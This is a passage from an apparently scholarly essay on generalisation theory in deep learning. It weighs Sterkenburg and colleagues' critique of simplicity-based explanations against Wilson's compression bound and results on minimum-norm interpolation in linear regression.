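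The survey compares the bounds by their form and assumptions and gives no values for real networks. It also overstates Nagarajan and Kolter's result by describing it as a proof that every uniform bound over a fixed set is vacuous in deep learning, when their proof concerned a particular linear problem.

### Simple classes and simple predictors

The philosophers Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise the explanations meant to replace the classical one. They argue that Belkin, Wilson and Bartlett and colleagues all identify a preference built into training, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and assume that simpler predictors generalise better. The classical advice also favoured simplicity, but it concerned the class of predictors rather than its individual members.

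A class of predictors can be simple even if each predictor in it is complex. For example, the finite-class bound for a million predictors holds even if each one is a random table of answers. Conversely, the functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, but their signs can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. The bound in the classical theorem depends on the capacity of the class and holds for any data distribution.

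The simplicity of a single predictor also depends on the language used to describe it, since one can always design a code in which a given lookup table takes a single bit. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual predictors to good generalisation in the way the classical theorem does for classes of predictors. They argue that, without such a theorem, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

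Wilson's bound appears to be such a theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that such bounds are tight only if the predictors that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, and that this is an assumption about the learning problem. In another footnote, they describe Wilson's theorem as essentially a form of structural risk minimisation, the classical method that adds a penalty for complexity to the training error. If so, the theorem may describe ordinary regularisation rather than a preference among perfect fits.

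Wilson's paper appeared before this criticism, but it contains the material for an answer that succeeds as a defence of certification. The theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one unrelated to the true rule. Nobody has to assume that a network is compressible, because one can compress it and measure the file. The classical theorem likewise guarantees a small gap for a small class, but whether the class contains a predictor with low training error depends on the problem.

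The theorem is still about classes of predictors, with a separate class for each length of file. The proof works because the number of files of at most b bits is small, fewer than 2^(b+1), and any other set of the same size would do equally well if it were fixed in advance. The theorem therefore does not make the simplicity of a single predictor an independent principle.

Wilson's explanation is incomplete because the bound does not show why training on photographs should produce compressible networks. Wilson cites evidence that both neural networks and real-world data favour short descriptions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues want this kind of claim defended. The bound also cannot get near the Bayes risk when labels are noisy, even with the shortest possible file.

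In their own discussion of noise, Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat the squeeze argument and conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous because they cannot fall below the noise level. This goes too far, because a bound slightly above the noise level can still be far better than guessing. They also take good generalisation to mean a small gap, and by that standard an interpolant that reaches the Bayes risk on very noisy labels generalises badly.

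Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simple predictors. One is to assume that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of induction that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They think this metaphysical assumption is too strong to explain much. Another possibility is that people create simple patterns when they select, frame and label data. This is plausible for photographs sorted into ten classes, but less so for text gathered from the internet with little curation.

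A more modest approach is to justify the preference separately for each kind of data. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have special statistical properties, including power-law scaling and correlations among many pixels, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach something of a retreat because it gives up the generality of the classical theory.

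In linear regression, giving up that generality has produced exact results. The effective-rank theorem identifies the covariances for which the minimum-norm interpolant is harmless. The algorithm selects for small norm whether or not interpolation is harmless, so this preference alone cannot explain the difference, and calling it simplicity adds nothing. The difference depends on how the norm fits the distribution of the inputs. The theorem also gives reason for caution about power laws as an explanation, because minimum-norm regression usually has an excess risk that persists as the sample grows when the eigenvalues of the covariance follow a power law. Power-law structure might explain why networks learn well from clean images without explaining why memorising wrong labels harms them so little.
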